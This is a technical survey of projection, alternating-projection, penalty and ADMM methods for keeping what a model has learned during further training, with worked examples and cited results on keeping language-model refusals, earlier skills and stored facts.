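# Projection and Constrained Optimization for Preserving What a Model Has Learned

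## Learned behavior as a constraint on the weights

Training a neural network on new data can damage what it already does well. One family of methods treats the old behavior as a constraint that the network must keep satisfying, and corrects the training whenever it violates the constraint. The correction is usually a projection, a move to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. Researchers use the same few projections to preserve a language model's refusals and stored facts, a classifier's earlier skills, and a robot's safety limits.

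In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, for safety on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, which contains nothing harmful. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to 66 percent of harmful test requests. In a second run, they projected every training step that conflicted with a small store of safety examples. With projection, the model gave harmful answers to 0.9 percent of the harmful test requests and solved 22.6 percent of the math test problems, compared with 24.8 percent without it.

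A model's attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that it answers harmfully. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute it in the usual way, by having another language model judge each answer safe or unsafe and taking the fraction judged unsafe.

Training on arithmetic does not always do this much damage. In *LoX* (2025), training LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K raised the rate from 0 to 11 percent when the model had first been trained on 65,600 alignment examples, and to 47 percent when it had been trained on 22,500. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports rates of 34 to 39 percent for the newer Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same dataset. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the rate rose only from 5.11 to 6.93 percent for that same model, and fell from 27.01 to 8.46 percent for Qwen-3-4B. The test questions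 and training settings differ between these papers, so their results can't be combined into a general rate.

### The constrained problem

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, written here as one long vector w. A loss L(w) measures how badly the model does on some set of data. For language models, it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. The gradient ∇L(w) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training lowers the loss by taking many small steps against the gradient, from w to w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size.

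Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the new loss and ignores the old one. The constrained version is

minimize L_new(w) subject to L_old(w) ≤ τ.

In the arithmetic case, L_new is the loss on the math problems and L_old is the loss on the safety examples. The constraint set consists of all weight settings w for which L_old(w) ≤ τ. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write safety-preserving fine-tuning in this form and suggest setting τ to the model's average safety loss before fine-tuning. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) introduced an older method, GEM, which has one such constraint for each earlier task. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) writes each constraint as a requirement that the loss on that task's stored examples not exceed its value just before the new task began.

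Forgetting is the rise in loss on earlier tasks after later training. If τ equals the loss on those tasks before fine-tuning, the constraint allows no forgetting, and a larger τ allows up to a fixed amount. Alssum and colleagues treat lost refusals as forgetting, with safety training as the first task and the user's data as the second. The loss can rise even when the earlier behavior has not been erased. Guo and colleagues raised attack success to as high as 85.7 percent with 100 harmless instruction examples, then brought it back to zero with ten safety examples.

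A method measures the old loss on a protected sample because it can't measure it on every case that matters. The protected sample is the finite data from which the method estimates the constraint set, and it can consist of old examples, stored facts, safe answers or observed costs. In the arithmetic case, it had 250 safety examples.

A constraint can also apply directly to the model's behavior. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the attack success rate to stay at or below a threshold ε. This is closer to what a developer wants, but it is hard to train on. The rate is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, so a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it, and its gradient gives no direction for training. Training has to use a smooth loss instead, which can be high even when the model behaves safely. For example, a model that refuses in words unlike the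 stored refusal has a high loss even though it has done no harm.

The same problem appears in four fields. In continual learning, a model learns one task after another, and the constraint caps its loss on examples from earlier tasks. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, and the constraint caps its expected cost, such as how often it collides with something. In model editing, researchers change single facts inside a trained model, and the constraint keeps the outputs for other facts unchanged. In safety retention, they fine-tune a language model that already refuses harmful requests, and the constraint limits how much worse it may get on refusals and other safe answers.

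### Projecting onto a half-space

The projection of w onto a set is the point in the set nearest to w. If w is already in the set, its projection is w itself. A closed convex set, one that includes its boundary and contains the line segment between any two of its points, has exactly one point nearest to w. Other sets may have several. For example, every point of a circle is equally near to its center. The constraint set of a neural network has no simple shape, and in general no formula gives its nearest point. Most methods therefore replace it with a flat set for which a formula exists.

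A half-space is the set of points v with a·v ≤ b, where a is a fixed vector, b is a fixed number, and a·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. In two dimensions it is everything on one side of a line, and a points straight across that line. Suppose w violates the condition, so that a·w > b. Moving parallel to the line leaves a·w unchanged and only adds distance, so the shortest way back runs along −a. Write the new point as w − ta. Its product with a is a·w − t‖a‖², where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Setting this equal to b gives t = (a·w − b)/‖a‖², and the projection is

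w − ((a·w − b)/‖a‖²) a if a·w > b, and w otherwise.

If a = (1, 2), b = 5 and w = (4, 3), then a·w = 10, which exceeds b by 5. Since ‖a‖² = 5, t = 5/5 = 1. The projection is (3, 1), where a·w = 5, and it lies √5, or about 2.24, from w. Lowering only the second weight until the condition holds would end at (4, 0.5), which is 2.5 from w.

A cap on a loss becomes a half-space once a straight-line approximation replaces the loss. Let w⁺ be the weights after a training step and g the gradient of L_old at w⁺. For weights near w⁺, L_old(w) is approximately L_old(w⁺) + g·(w − w⁺). Requiring this to be at most τ is one linear inequality in w, with g in the role of a. If the old loss is too high, the formula then moves the weights to

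w⁺ − ((L_old(w⁺) − τ)/‖g‖²) g.

Chen and colleagues apply this correction after each fine-tuning step. They also cap its size, because a very small gradient in the denominator would make the correction very large.

### Projecting onto a null space

Sometimes the requirement is stricter, and the outputs on certain inputs must not change at all. A linear layer with a single weight vector w maps an input x to the output x·w. (A real layer has many such vectors, and the same argument applies to each.) If the protected inputs are the rows of a matrix X, then Xw lists their outputs. A weight change Δ leaves all these outputs unchanged exactly when XΔ = 0. The changes that satisfy this equation form the null space of X.

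The formula for projecting onto it uses the pseudo-inverse X⁺, which runs the layer backwards as far as possible. For a list of desired output changes, it returns the smallest weight change that produces them, or that comes closest if none does. X⁺XΔ is therefore the smallest weight change with the same effect on the protected inputs as Δ. Subtracting it from Δ removes that effect:

PΔ = Δ − X⁺XΔ, with P = I − X⁺X,

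where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Since XX⁺X = X, the product XP is X − X = 0, as it should be. The part that P removes is perpendicular to the null space, so PΔ is also the nearest allowed change to Δ.

Let X have the single row (1, 2). Its pseudo-inverse is the column (0.2, 0.4), and P has the rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2). A proposed change Δ = (3, 1) would shift the protected output by 5. The projected change PΔ = (2, −1) shifts it by 2 − 2 = 0.

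This protection limits what the layer can learn for the new task. If the update is meant to raise the output for a new input (2, 1), the projected change raises it by only 3, compared with 7 for the original change. No allowed change can affect the output for the input (2, 4), because it points the same way as the protected input. Protecting a second input in another direction would leave P = 0, and the layer, which has only two weights, could then learn nothing more. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same limitation in model editing. There, a fact's "key" is the internal vector that serves as the layer's input for that fact. Projection weakens the edit, particularly if the edited fact's key overlaps strongly with existing keys.

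### Weights, steps and policies

These formulas can be applied to different objects, and Chen and colleagues apply them to the weights. They take a step first and then move the updated weights back. The size of this correction depends on how far the old loss exceeds τ, so it can also repair damage from earlier steps.

Other methods, including A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory), the method behind the 0.9 percent figure, project the step before taking it. Let d be the proposed step direction, which is minus the gradient of the new loss, and let g be the gradient of the old loss on the protected sample. If g·d is positive, a small step along d raises the old loss. A-GEM then applies the half-space formula with a = g and b = 0, replacing d with d − ((g·d)/‖g‖²) g. Because b is zero, the rule blocks a rise in the old loss but never requires a fall, so it may not reverse an earlier rise.

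Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, also project the step but take the model's current state into account. They write the safety condition as h(w) ≤ 0 and require ∇h·d ≤ −κh, with κ a positive constant. When the model violates the condition, h is positive and the step has to reduce it. When h is negative, it may rise somewhat. In model editing, *AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces the proposed change Δ to a weight matrix with its projection ΔP and searches for the best edit of that form.

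In reinforcement learning, one can project the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose a limit allows a risky action at most 10 percent of the time, and an update meant to increase reward has raised it to 30 percent. If there are only two actions, the nearest permitted policy takes the risky one 10 percent of the time. One then has to find weights that produce this policy. It matters whether one projects the policy or the weights, because a small change in weights can change behavior a lot and a large change can leave it almost the same.

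### Four strengths of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers four different promises in this literature.

Null-space projection can keep a linear layer's outputs on the protected sample exactly unchanged, because XPΔ = 0 however large the update is. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes AlphaEdit's central theoretical claim as being that editing provably leaves the model's behavior on preserved knowledge unaffected, and points out that the method computes its null space once, from a fixed sample. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside that sample. In the example above, the output for (1, 2) does not change, but the output for its neighbor (1, 2.5) shifts by −0.5. Even on the sample, the protection can be only approximate. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* gives AlphaEdit's projector as P = I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions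 that existing keys populate most densely. If those columns spanned all the existing keys, P would equal I − X⁺X. Because U includes only the densest directions, the edit's effect on existing keys is close to zero but not exactly zero.

A first-order guarantee applies to the linear approximation of a loss around the current weights, so it holds for the true loss only when steps are small. GEM depends on this guarantee and also assumes that the stored examples represent the old tasks. For an example with a single weight, let L_old(w) = w² and τ = 1, and suppose a step has ended at w = 3. The loss there is 9 and the gradient is 6, so the half-space formula subtracts (8/36) × 6, which gives w ≈ 1.67. The approximate loss is now exactly 1, but the true loss is about 2.8. A second correction reduces the true loss to about 1.3.

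Alssum and colleagues write that A-GEM formally ensures that the safety loss does not rise above its starting value, but for steps of finite size this is true only to first order. When harmful examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data, attack success under A-GEM reached 16.6 percent on the arithmetic task. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the two objectives. The curvature of the loss or the small protected sample may also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate these causes. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that their own method's condition keeps the weights inside the constraint set if the steps are infinitely small and the gradients exact, but that gradient estimates from small random batches can break it. They therefore propose adding a safety margin.

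A guarantee in expectation bounds an average, such as the mean loss over all the cases that a protected sample represents or an agent's mean cost. The average can stay within its bound even when some cases fail severely, as Entesari and Fazlyab prove with a short construction. Suppose that, out of 100 safety prompts, the loss is unchanged on 95 and rises by 1.9 on five. The mean rise is 0.095, within a limit of 0.1, but the probability of the stored safe answer on those five prompts has dropped to about 15 percent of its former value.

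The guarantee that matters most to the people who will use the model is one that holds with high probability on unseen cases. Under such a guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data, at most a fraction α of new cases break the condition. Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint has a similar form but covers only the 5,000 examples they stored. In their main experiments, at most 5 percent of these safety examples may get worse by more than 0.1.

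Extending it to new cases requires a statistical argument, and the simplest one needs fresh data. Suppose a finished model passes 250 independent test cases that were not used in its training. Then, with 95 percent confidence, its failure rate on cases from the same source is below about 1.2 percent, because a model that failed more often would pass all 250 less than one time in twenty. The 250 safety examples in the arithmetic case can't be used for this test because A-GEM used them to correct the training.

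## How alternating projections find a common point

A model usually has to satisfy more than one requirement. For example, a developer may want to keep the loss on refusals below one threshold and the loss on stored facts below another. Each threshold defines a constraint set, and the weights that satisfy both lie in the intersection of the two sets. Projecting onto each set may be easy even when projecting onto the intersection is hard. Projecting once onto each may not be enough, because the second projection can move the weights back out of the first set. Alternating projection repeats the two projections in turn until the weights barely change.

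John von Neumann proved that alternating projections between two subspaces converge to the point in their intersection nearest to the start. A subspace is a flat set that contains the origin, such as a line or a plane through it. The null space of a matrix of protected inputs is one example. If one matrix holds inputs about history and another holds inputs about medicine, the weight changes that disturb neither form the intersection of the two null spaces.

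Ginat (2018), in *The Method of Alternating Projections*, dates the theorem to 1949 and traces its extensions. In 1962 Halperin extended it to any finite number of subspaces, projected onto in a fixed, repeating order. The result also covers flat sets that miss the origin, as long as they share a point. Each equation of a linear system defines such a set, and projecting onto the equations one after another is the Kaczmarz method. In 1965 Bregman proved that alternating projections onto two closed convex sets converge to a common point if there is one. Engineers call this version projections onto convex sets.

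Ginat also describes a demonstration by Burkholder that uses a string and two paperclips. The clips divide the string into lengths x, y and z. Folding the right end over to the left clip and sliding the right clip to the fold makes y and z equal, which is a projection onto the plane y = z. Folding the left end over to the right clip and sliding the left clip to the fold makes x and y equal, which is a projection onto the plane x = y. Repeating the two folds moves the clips toward the points one third and two thirds of the way along the string. Each pair of folds cuts the left clip's distance from the one-third point to a quarter, so on a one-meter string three pairs bring it within 1.1 centimeters of that point.

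### Why the points converge

Let p be the projection of w onto a closed convex set, and let z be any other point of the set. The angle at p between the direction to w and the direction to z is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short move from p toward z would stay inside the set and come closer to w, so p would not be the nearest point. In a triangle with such an angle at p,

‖p − z‖² ≤ ‖w − z‖² − ‖w − p‖².

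The projection therefore brings w closer to every point of the set, and the squared distance to each falls by at least the square of the step's length. This is a special case of non-expansiveness, which means that projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them farther apart.

If z lies in all the sets, the inequality holds at every step, whichever set comes next. Summing over the steps shows that their squared lengths add up to at most the squared distance from the start to z, so the steps shrink to zero. The points also stay in a bounded region, so they come arbitrarily close to some point z* infinitely often. Because the steps between the sets shrink to zero, z* lies in every set. The distance to z* therefore never increases, and since it gets arbitrarily small, it goes to zero.

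The argument about the bounded region holds only in finitely many dimensions. In 2004, Hundal found a half-space and a convex cone in an infinite-dimensional space for which the distance from the projected points to the sets' only common point never shrinks to zero. *A family of alternating projection examples whose Cesàro means fail to converge* (Bauschke and Tung, 2026) gives a simpler family of such cases and shows that averaging the points does not help. A neural network has finitely many weights, so this failure can't occur there, but convergence can still be slow.

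### The angle sets the speed

Suppose two lines cross at the origin at an angle θ, and the starting point is on the second line at distance r from the origin. Projecting it onto the first line gives a point at distance r cos θ. Projecting back onto the second line multiplies the distance by cos θ again. Each full cycle therefore multiplies the error, which is the distance to the origin, by cos²θ, so after n cycles it is r(cos²θ)ⁿ.

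| Angle | Factor per cycle | Error left after 10 cycles | Cycles until under 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.0001% | 4 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 6% | 17 |
| 5° | 0.9924 | 93% | 604 |
| 1° | 0.9997 | 99.7% | about 15,100 |

The two planes in the string example meet at 60 degrees, which is why each pair of folds quarters the error.

Larger subspaces have several angles between them. In *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026), Noferini and Poloni prove von Neumann's theorem by choosing axes that pair the directions of one subspace with those of the other. Each pair has its own angle. A pair at zero degrees is a direction that both subspaces share, and the projections leave it unchanged. Each round of projections multiplies the error along every other pair by the squared cosine of its angle. Only the shared directions remain, so the limit is the projection onto the intersection. The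 smallest nonzero angle, called the Friedrichs angle, determines the overall speed of convergence.

In finitely many dimensions, the Friedrichs angle between two subspaces is always positive and the rate is linear, so the error falls by at least a fixed factor per cycle. That factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, so no fixed number of cycles guarantees a given accuracy for every pair of subspaces. In infinitely many dimensions, the angles within a single pair of subspaces can come arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the Friedrichs angle zero. Bauschke, Deutsch and Hundal (2007), in *Characterizing Arbitrarily Slow Convergence in the Method of Alternating Projections*, prove that no rate then holds for all starting points. For any sequence of numbers below 1 that decreases to zero, however slowly, there is a starting point whose error after every cycle is at least as large as the corresponding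 term. The rate is still linear if the Friedrichs angle is positive, which is equivalent to the sum of the two subspaces being closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points.

When a set is curved, alternating projection can converge more slowly than linearly, even in the plane. For example, a disc of radius 1 may rest on a horizontal line and touch it only at the origin. If alternating projection starts on the line at distance 1 from the origin, it is at distance 1/√(n + 1) after n cycles. It takes 99 cycles to reach 0.1 and 9,999 to reach 0.01. If the line passed through the inside of the disc, the rate would be linear.

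Transversality separates these cases. Two sets meet transversally at a point if no outward perpendicular of one is exactly opposite to an outward perpendicular of the other. Where the disc touches the line, the disc's outward perpendicular points straight down and one of the line's perpendiculars points straight up, so the condition fails. According to *Transversality and alternating projections for nonconvex sets* (2014), transversality guarantees a linear rate for any two closed sets in a finite-dimensional space, convex or not, if the process starts near the common point.

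When each set contains the weights that keep one loss under its cap, the outward perpendicular to the set's boundary points along that loss's gradient. Convergence is slow when the gradients point in almost opposite directions, so that lowering one loss raises the other. The weights that satisfy both caps then form a thin wedge, and the projections zigzag toward its tip.

### The nearest common point

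Alternating projection between subspaces converges to the common point nearest the start. With half-spaces and other convex sets, it still converges to a common point, but that point may not be the nearest.

Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020), in *On Dykstra's algorithm*, give an example with two half-planes. Set A contains the points (x, y) with y ≤ 0, and set B those with x + y ≤ 0. From (2, 2), projecting onto A gives (2, 0), and projecting that onto B gives (1, −1). This point is in both sets, so the process stops there, at distance √10 ≈ 3.16 from the start. The nearest common point is (0, 0), at distance 2.83. Projecting onto B first would have reached it in one step, so the common point the process finds depends on the order of the sets.

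Dykstra's algorithm, from 1983, finds the nearest common point in either order. It keeps one correction for each set, p for A and q for B, both zero at first. With v₀ as the starting point and P_A and P_B as the projections, cycle n computes

uₙ = P_A(vₙ₋₁ + pₙ₋₁), pₙ = vₙ₋₁ + pₙ₋₁ − uₙ,

vₙ = P_B(uₙ + qₙ₋₁), qₙ = uₙ + qₙ₋₁ − vₙ.

A correction records how far its set last pushed the point. Before projecting onto that set again, the algorithm takes the push back.

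In the example, the first cycle passes through the same points as before, (2, 0) and (1, −1), and stores p = (0, 2) and q = (1, 1). The second cycle adds p to (1, −1) to get (1, 1), then projects onto A to get (1, 0). It adds q to get (2, 1), then projects onto B to get (0.5, −0.5). Each further cycle halves the remaining distance to (0, 0). The first move toward A was unnecessary, because projecting the starting point onto B alone satisfies both conditions. The algorithm gradually undoes that move as the second entry of p shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and on toward zero.

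Noferini and Poloni explain why the limit is the nearest point. After every cycle the starting point equals vₙ + pₙ + qₙ, so the two corrections add up to the displacement between vₙ and the starting point. Each correction is perpendicular to its own set, or zero if projecting onto that set moves nothing. If the displacement between a common point and the start splits up this way, that point must be the nearest one. The point (1, −1) fails this test because it lies strictly inside A, so A's correction must be zero. B's correction lies along (1, 1), so it can't equal the displacement, which is (1, 3). On flat sets defined by equations, projecting onto the set removes the corrections, so von Neumann's method doesn't need them.

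Staying near the starting weights matters because the constraints cover only part of what a model does. Caps on the losses for refusals and stored facts don't protect the model's French or its ability to write code. Those abilities survive only as far as the weights stay close to where they were. Distance between weights is a rough measure of this, but an unnecessary move adds risk without helping to meet any constraint. For convex sets, alternating projection never moves away from the common point nearest the start, so it ends at most twice as far from the start as that point is.

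The starting point also matters. A method that projects the fine-tuned weights keeps as much of the new training as the constraints allow. To change the original model as little as possible, one would start from the original weights and add the new task as a constraint, for instance by capping its loss.

Dykstra's algorithm can stall. Let A be the numbers from 0 upward and B the numbers from 1 upward, and start at −100. Alternating projection goes to 0 and then finishes at 1. Dykstra's algorithm stores a correction of −100 for A, and for about a hundred cycles it jumps between 0 and 1 while the correction shrinks by 1 each time. Starting farther away can make the stall arbitrarily long. Vestini and Kempf (2025), in *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm*, point out that running a number of steps fixed in advance therefore doesn't guarantee ending closer to the answer. For half-spaces,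 the corrections change by a constant amount per cycle during a stall, so the algorithm can calculate by division how many cycles are left and skip them. On a test with a square and a line, their version detected the stall at the second cycle and skipped 14 cycles.

### When the sets do not meet

All these results assume joint realizability, which means that at least one weight setting satisfies all the constraints. But constraints can conflict, for example when a model can't reach the required loss on a new task without exceeding the loss cap on an old one.

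In a simple example from *The Güntürk-Thao theorem revisited* (2026), one set is the horizontal axis and the other is the single point (0, 1). The sets have no common point, so projections starting at (0, 0) alternate forever between (0, 1) and (0, 0), the nearest points of the two sets.

The same thing happens in general because each projection minimizes the distance between a point in one set and a point in the other. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) describes the method as holding one point fixed, choosing the closest point to it in the other set, and then swapping roles. The distance therefore never increases. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018) reviews Kopecká and Reich's result that, for two closed convex sets, the length of the steps converges to the distance between the sets. If the sets have a pair of nearest points,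 the iterates converge to such a pair. No such pair exists for the half-plane below the horizontal axis and the region above the curve y = 1/x, for positive x. These sets come arbitrarily close without touching, and the projections move right forever.

A gap between the sets can make the process faster. For example, the wedge of points with y ≥ |x| touches the horizontal axis at its tip. Starting from (7, 0), the process returns to the axis at x = 3.5, 1.75, 0.875 and so on, halving x each time without ever reaching the tip. If the wedge is raised by 1, the process returns to the axis at x = 3, 1 and 0, then stays there because it has reached the nearest pair of points. *Infeasibility and error bound imply finite convergence of alternating projections* (2020) proves that the process finishes in finitely many steps when the sets have no common point and satisfy an error bound, a condition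 on how fast they separate away from their nearest points.

When two constraints conflict, the result of training depends on which projection comes last, since the final weights satisfy that constraint and violate the other. A conflict is also hard to recognize from a short run, because sets that meet at a small angle can look much like sets that never meet. If two lines cross at 5 degrees, for example, the steps after ten cycles are still 93 percent as long as at the start.

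### Curved sets and inexact projections

The constraint set of a neural network is generally not convex, and without convexity alternating projection can get stuck even when a common point exists. Suppose the second set in the earlier example contains (5, 0) as well as (0, 1), so that (5, 0) lies in both sets. Starting from (0, 0), the projections still alternate between (0, 0) and (0, 1) and never reach (5, 0), because (0, 1) is closer to (0, 0). Guarantees for nonconvex sets therefore usually require starting close to a common point.

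Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2018), in *Inexact alternating projections on nonconvex sets*, ask how much error the projections can tolerate. They compute one projection exactly and allow the other to miss the true nearest point by up to a fraction ε of the distance to its set. Suppose that the exact method multiplies the gap between the sets by at most τ per cycle, and that near the common point the exact projection enlarges differences by at most a factor κ. The inexact method then multiplies the gap by at most τ + κε. It still converges at a linear rate if

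ε < (1 − τ)/κ.

The result requires that the process start near a common point, that successive steps meet at an angle of at least some fixed α, and that the set with the exact projection be prox-regular, meaning that every point close enough to it has a single nearest point. Then τ can be any number above cos α. For two lines, α is the angle θ between them and κ is 1, so the tolerated error is just under 1 − cos θ. That is 13 percent of the distance at 30 degrees but only 0.4 percent at 5 degrees. When sets are nearly aligned, the process converges slowly and tolerates little error.

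Drusvyatskiy and Lewis also prove that replacing the constraints with linear approximations, as the half-space formula does for a capped loss, is accurate enough. The error is at most proportional to the square of the distance to the set, so it becomes negligible as the weights get close to the set. In the earlier example with the loss w² capped at 1, three corrections reduce the distance to the true projection from 2 to 0.67, then 0.13, then 0.008. The proof requires that the constraint functions have continuous second derivatives and that, at the common point, the constraints that hold with equality have linearly independent gradients.

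These conditions are difficult to verify for a language model. Bellavia, Rebegoldi and Silei (2025) note in *An inexact alternating projection method with application to matrix completion* that checking transversality requires knowing a point in the intersection, which is what the method is meant to find. Their variant projects a weighted average of the last points in the two sets. With exact projections, and under a broad condition on the shape of the sets, it either diverges to infinity or converges from any starting point. They also prove convergence for an inexact version. But the limit is a stationary point of the distance between the sets, and such a point can be a trap like the one between (0, 0) and (0, 1).

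*Parallel Polyhedral Projection Method for the Convex Feasibility Problem* (2025) allows approximate projections onto every set, but the sets must be convex. *A Quadratically Convergent Alternating Projection Method for Nonconvex Sets* (2025) allows nonconvex sets and converges faster, with the error roughly squaring at each step near a solution. However, the evaluation error at each step must be no larger than a multiple of the squared constraint violation.

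For smooth surfaces, inexact projections can also preserve most of an intended change. In *Retractions by Alternating Projections*, Chen, He and Huang (2026) start from a point that lies on two surfaces and take a small step along their intersection. The step leaves both surfaces slightly, and alternating projections bring the point back. If the surfaces meet cleanly, the point ends where the step was aimed, up to an error much smaller than the step. Meeting cleanly means that the directions common to both surfaces are exactly the directions along their intersection. This condition is weaker than transversality. For example, two lines that cross in three-dimensional space meet cleanly but not transversally.

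In all these results, the permitted error shrinks as the point approaches the sets. If each cycle on the two lines instead adds an error of up to a fixed size e, the point can settle as far as e/sin²θ from the crossing, where the error added per cycle equals the progress made. That distance is 4e at 30 degrees and about 132e at 5 degrees. A constraint set estimated from a finite sample has this kind of error, because more projections don't correct the sampling error.

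## Penalties, multipliers and the alternating direction method

Alternating projection requires finding the nearest point that satisfies each constraint. When the constraint is a cap on a neural network's loss, finding that point is itself a training problem. Penalty and multiplier methods instead add a term that penalizes violations to the new training loss and minimize the sum with ordinary gradient steps.

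### A fixed penalty stops short

Suppose a model has a single weight w, its new loss is ½(w − 3)², and it keeps its old behavior only if w ≤ 1. The best allowed weight is 1. A quadratic penalty replaces the constraint with a term that is zero when w ≤ 1 and equals (ρ/2)(w − 1)² otherwise, where ρ is a fixed positive number. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

w = 1 + 2/(1 + ρ).

The sum of the new loss and the penalty is smallest at w = 2 for ρ = 1, at w = 1.2 for ρ = 9 and at w = 1.02 for ρ = 99. No finite ρ puts the minimum at w = 1, where the constraint holds, because the penalty is flat there while the new loss still falls at a rate of 2 as w increases. A large ρ also slows training, since gradient descent on the sum diverges unless the step size is below 2/(1 + ρ).

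A penalty proportional to the violation itself, c·max(0, w − 1), does give exactly w = 1 if c is at least 2. But the required c depends on the slope of the new loss at the solution, which we don't know in advance. The penalty also has a kink at the boundary, and fixed-size steps can jump back and forth across it.

*ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) measured the effect of a fixed penalty on a small network whose two outputs should satisfy a known equation. On 100,000 test inputs, the penalty reduced the largest violation from 17.13 to 7.77 percent. The mean violation stayed at about 1.5 percent, and the mean prediction error rose from 0.34 to 0.94 percent.

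### Adjusting the price

A multiplier is a price on violating the constraint that changes during training. The Lagrangian adds this price, λ ≥ 0, to the new loss:

L(w, λ) = ½(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1).

For a given λ, the minimizer is w = 3 − λ. A price of 2 therefore gives the right answer exactly. A price of 1 leaves w at 2, and a price of 3 pushes it down to 0, which gives up more of the new task than necessary. To find the right price, one alternates between minimizing L over w and updating

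λ ← max(0, λ + α(w − 1)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while w violates the constraint and falls when there is room to spare. Starting from λ = 0, the result depends on α:

| α | w in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 |
| 1.5 | 3, 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 |
| 2 | 3, −1, 3, −1, 3 |

The overshoot occurs because λ accumulates past violations. When w first satisfies the constraint, λ may already be too high, and it falls only while w stays below the limit. Neural network training adds delay because the weights usually take one or a few gradient steps per update of λ instead of reaching the minimum.

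In the last row, w never equals 1, but its average over each pair of rounds does. This holds more generally. Each update raises λ by at least α times the current violation, counting slack as negative. Summing over n rounds gives

average violation ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/(αn).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation over training therefore falls to zero or below. The weights at any one step, including the last, can still violate the constraint. When the constraints are convex, the average of the weights from all steps violates them by no more than the average violation, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The same problem affects policies trained with constrained reinforcement learning and language models trained on human feedback with a safety constraint.

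Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011) point out in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* that the method needs conditions that often fail, even for convex problems. For example, if the new loss were −w, L would have a minimum only when the multiplier was 1.

The augmented Lagrangian, which Hestenes and Powell proposed in the late 1960s, combines the price with the quadratic penalty. For a constraint that holds with equality at the answer, as here, it is

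½(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1) + (ρ/2)(w − 1)²,

and the price update becomes λ ← λ + ρ(w − 1). With ρ = 9, the first round gives w = 1.2, just as the penalty alone did. But λ then rises to 1.8, and the next two rounds give 1.02 and 1.002. The penalty no longer has to be huge, because the price supplies the missing slope at the boundary. Using ρ as the step size also prevents the oscillation in this example. After each update, the slope of the new loss and the price cancel exactly (1.2 − 3 + 1.8 = 0), so only the remaining violation needs correcting.

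### The three steps of ADMM

The quadratic penalty ties the new loss and the constraint together in one minimization, which may be hard even when each part is easy alone. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), from the mid-1970s, separates them again. It keeps two copies of the weights, x for the new loss f and z for the constraint set C, and uses multipliers to make them agree. With u as the multiplier divided by ρ, each iteration has three steps:

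1. x ← the minimizer of f(x) + (ρ/2)‖x − z + u‖²
2. z ← the projection of x + u onto C
3. u ← u + x − z

The first step trains on the new task while staying near z − u. (Lisa, a method for fine-tuning language models safely, includes a similar "proximal" term.) The second step is an ordinary projection, and the third adds the remaining difference between the results of the first two steps to a running total. ADMM needs a projection only onto C, and any further constraints can go into the first step. If there are many sets, ADMM can also project onto all of them in parallel and average the results, with a separate running total for each set.

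For an example with two weights, let f(x) = ½(x₁ − 3)² + (3/2)(x₂ − 1)², let C be the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, and let ρ = 1. Fine-tuning without the constraint ends at (3, 1), so the method starts from z = (3, 1) and u = (0, 0). The first step is then x₁ = (3 + z₁ − u₁)/2 and x₂ = (3 + z₂ − u₂)/4.

| Iteration | x | z | u | New loss at z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
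| 2 | (2, 0.5) | (1.75, 0.25) | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.625 |
| 3 | (1.75, 0.5) | (1.625, 0.375) | (1.375, 1.375) | 1.531 |
| Limit | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |

The first z is the projection of the fine-tuned weights, which is where a method that projects only once would stop. It is the allowed point nearest to those weights, but not the best one for the new task. The new loss rises three times as steeply in the second weight as in the first, so it is better to move the first weight further from its fine-tuned value and the second less. ADMM finds this compromise because it takes the new loss into account again after every projection.

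In this example, z satisfies the constraint at every iteration, while x violates it each time, by 2, 0.5 and 0.25, so z is the better copy to keep when stopping before convergence.

Boyd and colleagues prove convergence for any ρ > 0 under two assumptions. Both parts of the problem must be convex (and closed, a technical condition), and the Lagrangian must have a saddle point, which requires that some point satisfy all the constraints. Then the difference between x and z goes to zero, the loss approaches the lowest value the constraints allow, and the multiplier approaches its optimal value. The copies x and z need not converge without further assumptions. ADMM often reaches modest accuracy within a few tens of iterations but can be very slow to reach high accuracy. It still converges when the first two steps are solved inexactly if, for example, their errors have a finite sum.

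### Douglas–Rachford splitting and nonconvex sets

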